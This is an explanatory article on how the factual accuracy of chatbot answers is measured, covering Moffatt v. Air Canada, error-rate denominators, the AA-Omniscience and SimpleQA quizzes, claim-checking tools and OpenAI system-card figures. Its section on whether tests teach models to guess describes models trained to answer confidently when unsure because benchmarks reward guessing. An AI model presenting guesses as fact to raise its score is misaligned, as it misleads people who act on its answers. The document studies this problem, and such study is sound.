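# Factual accuracy of chatbot answers that people act on: how it is measured and where it fails

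## Accuracy, grounding and reliance

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and people now ask chatbots about symptoms, tenancies, voting rules, savings and the news. The best-known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which produce text from statistical patterns in a large body of writing. A false answer can be fluent and read much like a true one, so researchers, regulators and developers try to measure how often the answers are right. The percentages they report are hard to compare, partly because they count different things as errors.

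*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates most of the difficulties. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who needed to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets totalling 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted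 that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to "double-check" one part of its website against another, and that it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, meaning to act on its answer without checking it. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

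### Four questions about one answer

An answer is factually accurate if its statements are true of the world. The chatbot's reply was inaccurate because its statement about claims after travel was false.

An answer is grounded if the document or source it should rest on supports it. Air Canada's reply was ungrounded as well as false, since the page it linked to gave the opposite rule. But answers often have only one of the two properties, groundedness or accuracy. If Air Canada's page had carried an out-of-date policy, a reply that copied the page faithfully would have been grounded but false. A model can also answer correctly while citing an irrelevant or incorrect source, as Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*.

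An answer can also pass both tests and still be too incomplete to act on. Suppose the reply had stopped after its opening sentence, which gave only the undisputed fact that Air Canada offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers. A customer in a hurry could have read it, paid full price and planned to claim the discount later, because the sentence leaves out the one condition that matters. A measure that counts only false statements would give this shorter reply a perfect score.

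The passage that the tribunal quoted gives no hint that the rule might be otherwise. A chatbot can signal uncertainty by hedging or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Unlike the truth of a single reply, calibration can be assessed only over many replies. Abstention also has to be assessed over a large sample, because a model that abstained on everything would never be wrong but would be useless. Some tests try to balance avoiding errors with giving useful answers by using scoring rules that penalise wrong guesses.

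People often call these failures hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. This definition covers both inaccuracy and lack of grounding, so two studies can report "hallucination rates" that measure different things. The rate also depends on the denominator. If a model faces 100 questions, answers 48 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 40, a headline could correctly say that it was wrong on 12% of all the questions, 20% of the questions it attempted, or 23% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

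Lists of AI hallucinations often include *Moffatt*, perhaps mistakenly. The exchange took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The false sentence may have come from a language model or from a script an employee wrote, but the source made no difference to the customer.

### Three ways to judge an answer

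The easiest method is to compare the reply with a reference answer that the test's designers have fixed in advance. Suzgun and colleagues did this for two weeks in February 2026. Each day they collected BBC News articles, had a language model write five-option questions about details in them, and put the questions to six chatbots. There were 2,100 questions in all, and a program marked each chosen option right or wrong. Such a test needs questions with one short, settled answer, and someone has to retire an answer once the facts change. The score doesn't show how the model arrived at its choice, so the team recorded citations separately. Multiple-choice questions also include a set of options that no real user supplies. The researchers ran one day's questions with and without the options, and had three language models grade the free replies against the reference answers. Accuracy was 16–17%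 lower on average without the options.

Longer answers rarely have a single reference text to match, so researchers check them against evidence. A checker splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single checkable fact, then finds documents relevant to each claim and decides whether they support it. Because this is slow, researchers often use a model grader, a language model that judges another model's answers. The result can be no better than the evidence. A checker with Air Canada's bereavement page would have caught the false rule, but one with only the chatbot's own help text would have passed it if that text contained the same mistake. This method also misses omissions, because a missing condition leaves no claim to check.

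Human judges can notice what an answer leaves out. If an answer about chest pain never mentions calling an ambulance, a doctor will see that and can weigh the omission more heavily than a wrong date. To keep judges consistent, designers often give them a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer to one particular question should meet. This method takes qualified people, a lot of their time, and some measure of how often they agree. But an expert still reads an answer differently than a worried user would, and cannot tell what the user will do next.

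Users' own judgments are far easier to collect but much weaker evidence of accuracy. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 95% of those who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful. But users can find an answer helpful before they learn it is wrong, as Moffatt presumably did on the day of the booking. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 44% of US adults were "not too" or "not at all" confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots.

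### Counting claims and counting answers

A score of 97% can describe claims or whole answers, and the gap between the two is wide. If each claim is right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then the chance that an answer of n claims contains at least one error is 1 − pⁿ. For 20 claims at 97% each:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

A model that gets 97% of its claims right would make at least one error in about 46% of its 20-claim answers. The figure is 14% for answers with five claims and 78% for answers with 50. To reduce the 20-claim figure to 5%, the model would need to get about 99.7% of its claims right.

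Errors within an answer are probably not independent. Many chatbots perform retrieval, a search for documents before or while answering, and retrieving the wrong document can make a whole paragraph wrong. With 20 claims per answer and 97% of claims correct, only 3% of answers would contain an error if every answer were either all right or all wrong, but 60% would if no answer had more than one error. A user therefore cannot tell from claim-level accuracy alone how likely the next answer is to contain a mistake.

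Some claims matter more than others. The reply to Moffatt correctly said that the fares existed but was wrong about when passengers could apply for them. Counting claims gives both statements equal weight, though the false one cost Moffatt money. Grading whole answers can give too much weight to minor errors, since a long and otherwise sound explanation with one misspelt name fails just as badly as a dangerous one. Some graders weight errors by their seriousness, which helps but adds another judgement that people can disagree about.

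### Stakes and reliance

Seriousness depends on what people do with an answer. A simple way to write this down is:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that the user acts on the wrong answer unchecked × cost of acting on it

Suppose a thousand people each ask a chatbot one question. The chatbot gets 5% of the questions wrong, and 60% of the people who get a wrong answer act on it without checking, so 30 people act on a wrong answer (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60). A better version gets only 3% wrong, but users have come to trust it, and 90% of those who get a wrong answer now act on it without checking. That leaves 27 people (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.90). The error rate has fallen by 40%, but the number of people acting on a wrong answer has fallen by only 10%. If reliance had risen to 100%, that number would have stayed at 30 despite the lower error rate.

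The middle term concerns only wrong answers, which makes it hard to estimate. People catch an absurd reply more easily than a plausible one, so a model that stops making absurd mistakes may be left with errors that almost everyone accepts, even if users' checking habits don't change. Researchers have experimented with confidence labels on answers, which could in principle reduce reliance on the doubtful ones without affecting the rest. Blanket advice to check everything can also do harm that the formula omits, since people can lose out by ignoring a correct answer or waiting a week to confirm it.

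The cost term varies more than either of the others. A wrong opening time wastes an afternoon. Moffatt stood to lose several hundred dollars. A person who reads that crushing chest pain is indigestion may leave a heart attack untreated and die. An average score over a mixed set of questions gives the chest pain answer the same weight as the opening time.

### How many people ask, and how many check

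So many people use chatbots that even small error rates matter. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, according to OpenAI data in Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. A February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, with 20% of all adults using them for medical advice and 13% for news. In the same survey, 60% read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% of adults read machine-written answers without using chatbots.

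Health is the best-documented subject. In June 2026, Kikuchi and colleagues, also at Pew, asked US adults about eight specific health reasons for using a chatbot. They found that 34% named at least one, 25% used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Most of the difference from February's 20% probably comes from the wording, since a person who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result may not think of that as medical advice. KFF found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's own count, in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), is more than 40 million people asking ChatGPT healthcare questions every day.

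Reported use is lower for law, money and news, and each survey measures it against a different group. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law-reform organisation JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Among those with a dispute, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it, or about 7% of the whole sample. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so the figure may overstate use. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the share of all adults is closer to 14%. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts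 weekly use for news at 10% across the countries it surveyed, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source of news.

None of these surveys measured the middle term of the formula, the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer unchecked, but they offer indirect evidence that differs by subject. Legal users seem fairly careful. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE sample relied on the chatbot alone, and chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were also less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), so the extra sources were not always expert ones. In health, KFF (2026) found in an earlier poll, from February and March, that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of them may have acted on the answer first, and some of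 the remaining 42% may have checked it elsewhere or not acted on it.

A little under half of the people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% click through this often. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how often they check sources.

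Some young investors seem willing to rely on AI alone even though they know its answers can be wrong. For *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. While 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on the AI's output alone. The last two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have held both views.

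Who pays for a mistake also varies. Moffatt could recover the money because the chatbot belonged to a company that owed its customer a duty of care. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about an investment or an eviction may have no such claim. In *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, the Legal Services Board warns that people who use an AI legal tool directly may lack the protections of using a regulated lawyer. In the FCA's survey, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the official schemes if the advice went wrong.

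## Short factual questions answered from memory

The simplest tests that use reference answers are quizzes of short factual questions, which the model must answer without searching the web or reading a document. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has run one such quiz, AA-Omniscience, since November 2025. Unlike most quizzes, it takes points away for wrong answers.

### How the quiz works

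*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than Python.

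Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. A model that fails half of them should therefore fail a smaller share of ordinary people's questions, most of which are about things that thousands of web pages explain. The questions are all in English, and many rely on American or British sources. The team also acknowledges that questions written by GPT-5 might favor GPT-5 and related models.

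Each model receives a question and an instruction to reply with only the answer. If it does not know, it should make that clear, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", though the instruction does not specify how much better.

A model grader then compares the reply with the reference answer and gives one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model abstains by replying that it cannot be certain without checking a table, the grade is "not attempted". The team chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the initial grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models.

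Some grades depend on details that few users would care about. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct for 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for 28 million. Changing the grader can therefore change scores slightly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of AA-Omniscience and several other tests, and reported slightly higher scores as a result.

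Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that were too easy to show differences between current models, as well as the 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors.

Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on version 1, although the models had not changed. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 15. If the company drops 20 easy questions that the model answered correctly, it has 40 right and 25 wrong out of 80. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and its share of wrong answers rises from 25% to 31%. Scores from version 1 therefore cannot be compared with scores from version 1.1.

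### SimpleQA and its faulty answer key

The format became standard with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered it without seeing the first answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong. A typical question asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

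This procedure still let some mistakes through. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the team found real problems with 2.8% of them, and it estimated an error rate of around 3% for the whole set. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. An error rate that size hardly mattered in 2024, when the best model in the study answered 43% of the questions correctly, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two models that both scored above 95%.

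Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems with the original SimpleQA. It included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model's knowledge of one narrow subject counted over a hundred times. Some reference answers were wrong, and others were unreasonably exact. For example, an answer that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

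The Google team removed duplicates and questions with more than one defensible answer, corrected other reference answers, and set acceptable ranges for numerical answers. The final set had 1,000 questions. The team also recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step. Resolving conflicts between sources and adding the ranges raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4, even though the model had not changed. The team then discarded questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

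### Three error rates from the same replies

AA-Omniscience reports three main figures. If c is the number of correct replies, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, which also include abstentions and partial answers.

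Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic ran the quiz itself, before version 1.1 came out, and used three grades instead of four. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 26.6%. The table gives three error rates each for Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model.

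| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Declined | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct replies | 49.9% | 78.6% |

Anthropic calls the share of all questions answered incorrectly the most direct measure of factual hallucination. Artificial Analysis instead divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of all replies that were not correct, including abstentions, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

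The choice of measure also changes which of the two models looks better. Mythos 5 got a smaller share of questions wrong, both overall and among those it attempted. But it rarely abstained when it lacked the right answer, so its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' formula is far higher. Mythos 5 is the safer of the two for someone who acts on whatever answer comes back. Its hallucination rate is useful more narrowly, for judging how the model behaves on questions beyond its knowledge.

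Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can get worse when the model learns something. If Sonnet 5 learned the answers to half of the questions it had declined, it would give no more wrong answers than before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67% because there would be fewer non-correct replies to divide by.

The oddity also affects Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination, measured by this formula, a weight of 5%. For example, a model might answer 68% of questions correctly, answer 22% incorrectly and abstain on 10%. If it learned to answer one more question in every hundred correctly instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination.

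### When a guess is worth making

The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. That is only one possible price. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that has probability q of being right can expect this from answering:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

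q > k / (1 + k)

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining to answer scores zero. With k = 1, as in the net score, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 9, the threshold is 90%. With k = 0, as in a test that counts only correct answers, the threshold is zero and the model should guess every time.

The value of k should be higher when acting on a wrong answer could do more harm, so it should be far higher for a question about the maximum dose of a medicine than for one about the year a film was released.

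A change in k can also reverse a ranking. Consider two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 40 |
| Wrong | 22 | 4 |
| Abstained | 10 | 56 |
| Score when a wrong answer costs 1 | 46 | 36 |
| Score when a wrong answer costs 9 | −130 | 4 |

Model A is 10 points ahead when k is 1, level when k is about 1.6, and 134 points behind when k is 9. At k = 9, A would also lose to a model that abstained on every question, which would score zero. Wei and colleagues proposed a score of this type for SimpleQA and noted that, with a penalty of 9, a model needs to get at least 90% of its attempted answers right to stay above zero. None of the models they tested in 2024 reached 90%.

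The comparison is slightly unfair to A, because a model can only apply a threshold it has been given. A might have abstained far more often if the instructions had included a nine-point penalty for wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience instruction does not mention a penalty, so the quiz partly measures how each model interprets the word "better".

Wei and colleagues used an F-score as their main single figure. It combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, and equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n) for c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n abstentions. Guessing can still raise this score. Adam Kalai pointed out to the team that a model gains from any guess with at least an even chance of being right, but the break-even point is lower, at half the model's current F-score. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than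 a 19% chance of being right.

### Do the tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues developed the point into a general explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that a model can learn patterns in text, such as spelling rules, and apply them to new cases, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once in the training text, or never, the model has little basis for an answer, and if it always gives a date anyway, it will often be wrong.

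The model could still avoid a false statement by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that developers train this behavior out of it, because most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention (k is zero, in the terms used above). A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher, so a developer who picks by score will choose it. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests and stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. They think adding separate tests for hallucination will not be enough while the leading rankings still reward guesses.

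Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, adding that the incentive affects laboratories as well as models. Its general ranking has since adopted part of the remedy, but still gives accuracy twice the weight of restraint. Another knowledge test in the ranking, HLE-Diamond, gives credit only for correct answers.

Scoring may not fully explain why models guess, because models that faced the same public tests differ widely in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o abstained on 1% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75%. Haas and colleagues found a similar split a year later: Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%. When they did answer, the two were right about equally often (56% and 54%). If accuracy-only tests pushed every developer towards guessing, Anthropic evidently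 resisted, though Claude's F-score was about half of Gemini's as a result. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that this lower score supports their argument that tests penalize models for abstaining.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If they can't, a new scoring rule would only make them abstain at random. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and every model overstated it. They also put each question to the models 100 times. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, the best-calibrated model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. The models' answers therefore carried some usable information about their reliability, even though their stated confidence was too high.

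Anthropic's results suggest that a model can use such information. According to figures in the system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 49% of the questions correctly and 35% incorrectly, and declined about 16%. Its successor, Sonnet 5, declined about 11 percentage points more. Wrong answers fell by 8.5 points and right answers by only about 2, or roughly four fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost. If Sonnet 5 had chosen its extra abstentions at random from the questions Sonnet 4.6 answered, it would have lost more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic warns that problems in the second half of Sonnet 5's training may have affected these results, so the change can't be confidently attributed to deliberate teaching.

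One problem with penalizing wrong answers is that a model can rank well by refusing to answer. When AA-Omniscience launched, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36, though even the most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one, which would lower the threshold for answering to a one-in-three chance of being right. That would discourage useless caution, but it would also reward answers with a 40% chance of being right, and someone about to act on such an answer would probably prefer not to have it.

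### The results so far

In the first results, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates, measured as shares of their non-correct replies, were 81% and 64% respectively. By these figures, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 on about 39%, so GPT-5 gave about 600 more wrong answers despite having the same accuracy.

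Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but were not reliably better at declining the ones they would get wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, got only 16% of the questions right, yet its hallucination rate was 26%, well below either accuracy leader's. Rankings also differed by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health, so the overall winner was not the best choice for every user.

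A year later, in early November 2026, scores were much higher on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though this version was harder. A different model led on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of its non-correct replies. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

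Fable 5.1's published accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrong, or 69% of those it did not get right. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and a little under 5% wrong, and that it abstained or gave partial answers on the rest. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is the case for almost any question on which someone is about to spend money or take medicine.

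Argon's 4% also needs careful interpretation. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It was wrong on only 2–4% of all the questions, but it left at least half of them unanswered or only partly answered. That is excellent for a user who wants to avoid false statements, but a user who needs an answer would often have to look elsewhere.

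Using a different set of 3,000 questions can shift a net score like Fable 5.1's by about three points in either direction, so the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 may be due to chance. Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

Some replies credited to Fable 5.1 may also have come from another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested its predecessor, Fable 5, in June, it used an Anthropic system that passes questions flagged by a safety filter to Claude Opus 4.8. The system did this in about 8% of tasks across the tests, mostly on scientific questions from AA-Omniscience and similar quizzes. The board lists Fable 5.1 with a similar fallback switched on. For users, the blended score may be more realistic, since Anthropic's filter would pass on the same sorts of questions in ordinary use.

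### What changes when a chatbot can search

Most of these errors would disappear if the models could look things up. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search. This is unsurprising, because SimpleQA's question writers had to supply a web page supporting each answer. A score of 55% from memory is therefore very weak evidence of how often the same model would get a similar question wrong with web access.

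Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters when a model can search. The model needs some background knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise what an acronym stands for before using it in a query, and it has to recognise when it needs to search. On this view, abstentions in the quiz are informative about a chatbot with search, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer, while one that is confidently wrong may answer without searching. The reasoning is plausible, but the quiz cannot confirm it because the models in it cannot search.

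A chatbot that searches can also make errors that a closed-book test cannot detect, such as trusting a poor source over a good one or misreporting what a good source says. The FACTS Leaderboard, another set of accuracy tests, scores memory and search separately. With search switched off, tests on recent news mostly measure how old a model's training data is. AA-Omniscience mostly avoids this problem because models could have learned the answers to more than 98% of its original questions before 2025. For the same reason, it cannot show how a chatbot would handle a tax threshold that changed last month, where the remembered answer is wrong and the chatbot must search to find the right one.

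## Checking every claim in a long answer

ChatGPT's longer replies have no reference answer to compare them with, so OpenAI counts their factual errors by checking the individual claims in each reply. The resulting percentages depend on decisions made at every step, which are easiest to see in a short reply.

### One reply, claim by claim

Suppose a person born in 1964 asks when they can claim US Social Security retirement benefits, and a chatbot gives this (invented) reply:

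> You can claim from age 62. Your full retirement age is 66, and claiming before it permanently reduces your monthly payment. Franklin Roosevelt signed the program into law in 1935. Good luck with your decision!

The checker, usually a language model, first extracts the atomic claims. The last sentence contains none, and the other three contain five. It then rewrites each claim to be self-contained, so that "Your full retirement age is 66" becomes a statement about people born in 1964. The correct age is 66 for people born between 1943 and 1954, so a checker that left out the birth year could find a page supporting the claim and wrongly pass it.

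Next, the checker searches for evidence on each claim and gives it a label.

| Self-contained claim | Label |
|---|---|
| A person born in 1964 can claim Social Security retirement benefits from age 62 | Supported |
| The full retirement age for a person born in 1964 is 66 | Not supported (it is 67) |
| Claiming before full retirement age permanently reduces the monthly payment | Supported |
| Franklin Roosevelt signed the Social Security program into law | Supported |
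| The Social Security program became law in 1935 | Supported |

Many checkers have only these two labels, so a true claim for which the search finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one.

If S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, then:

precision = S / T = 4 / 5 = 80%

Precision on its own rewards a model for saying little. A reply that stopped after "You can claim from age 62" would score 100%. A second measure, F1@K, therefore also gives credit for the amount of correct information, up to a target of K supported claims that the tester chooses:

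recall = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 8, the full reply has 50% recall and an F1@K of 62%, while the one-sentence reply has 12.5% recall and an F1@K of 22%.

The two claims about Roosevelt are true but no help to someone planning their retirement. Without them, precision falls from 80% to 67%. The false claim is also the expensive one, since a person who believed it and claimed at 66 would get almost 7% less each month for life. And the reply never mentions that the payment keeps growing for people who wait until 70. Neither measure can detect that omission, because F1@K counts supported claims without asking which ones the user needed. (HealthBench, a health test with a rubric for each question, can penalise omissions.)

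### From biographies to any subject

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure the precision of biographies by checking each atomic fact against Wikipedia. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested several tools of this kind and reported that FActScore's way of extracting claims works only for biographies.

SAFE, which a team led from Google DeepMind published in 2024, extended the approach to other subjects by searching the web. It also added a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question. Its developers also proposed a metric called F1@K. SAFE's labels matched those of paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The developers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76.

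Song, Kim and Iyyer published VeriScore later the same year. It extracts only verifiable claims, which leaves out advice and opinion. It uses the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Song and colleagues dropped SAFE's relevance check because they found that it discarded many verifiable claims.

These differences greatly affect how many claims each tool counts. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran both tools on 380 long answers averaging 465 words. SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer and VeriScore extracted 34. One false claim in a typical answer would therefore lower precision by about one percentage point under SAFE and three under VeriScore. The claims extracted can also vary between runs of the same tool. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half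 of them.

### OpenAI's tests on typical conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model in August 2025, describes how the company used this method on ChatGPT. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access check the answers for major and minor errors. It then calculated the share of factual claims that contained an error of either kind, which it calls the hallucination rate, and the share of answers that contained at least one major error.

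| Model and predecessor | Fall in share of claims with any error | Fall in share of answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's fast version, compared with GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
| GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with o3 | 65% | 78% |

These reductions are relative, so a 65% fall could mean going from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would be very different for users.

The larger falls in the second column are surprising because, if errors are independent of one another, a fall in the share of wrong claims produces a smaller percentage fall in the share of answers with an error. In the earlier example of 20-claim answers with 3% of claims wrong, cutting the claim error rate by 65% would reduce the share of answers with an error from 46% to 19%, a fall of 58%. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's result is that major errors fell faster than minor ones, but the newer models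 may also have made fewer claims per answer or concentrated their errors in fewer answers.

OpenAI ran a second test on public prompts, which asked for biographies or for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts. Its older model o3 listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten by searching the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models being tested could search. But o3 also graded its own answers. If it tended to mark its own false claims as true, the real gap would be wider than the published one.

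OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% on typical conversations for GPT-5.2's reasoning version with web search in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. If the rate is per claim, as it was in August, 1% would still mean at least one error in about 18% of 20-claim answers, assuming independent errors, though many of them would be minor. Across all subjects, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better.

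### Conversations that users had flagged

When most answers contain no error, a test needs a great many typical conversations to tell two models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test on harder material, using anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The test measured how often a new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and the improvement was largest when the models had very little time to reason.

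OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than the error rates in everyday use, because it chose conversations in which models are prone to error. Users therefore can't infer from them how often ChatGPT is wrong.

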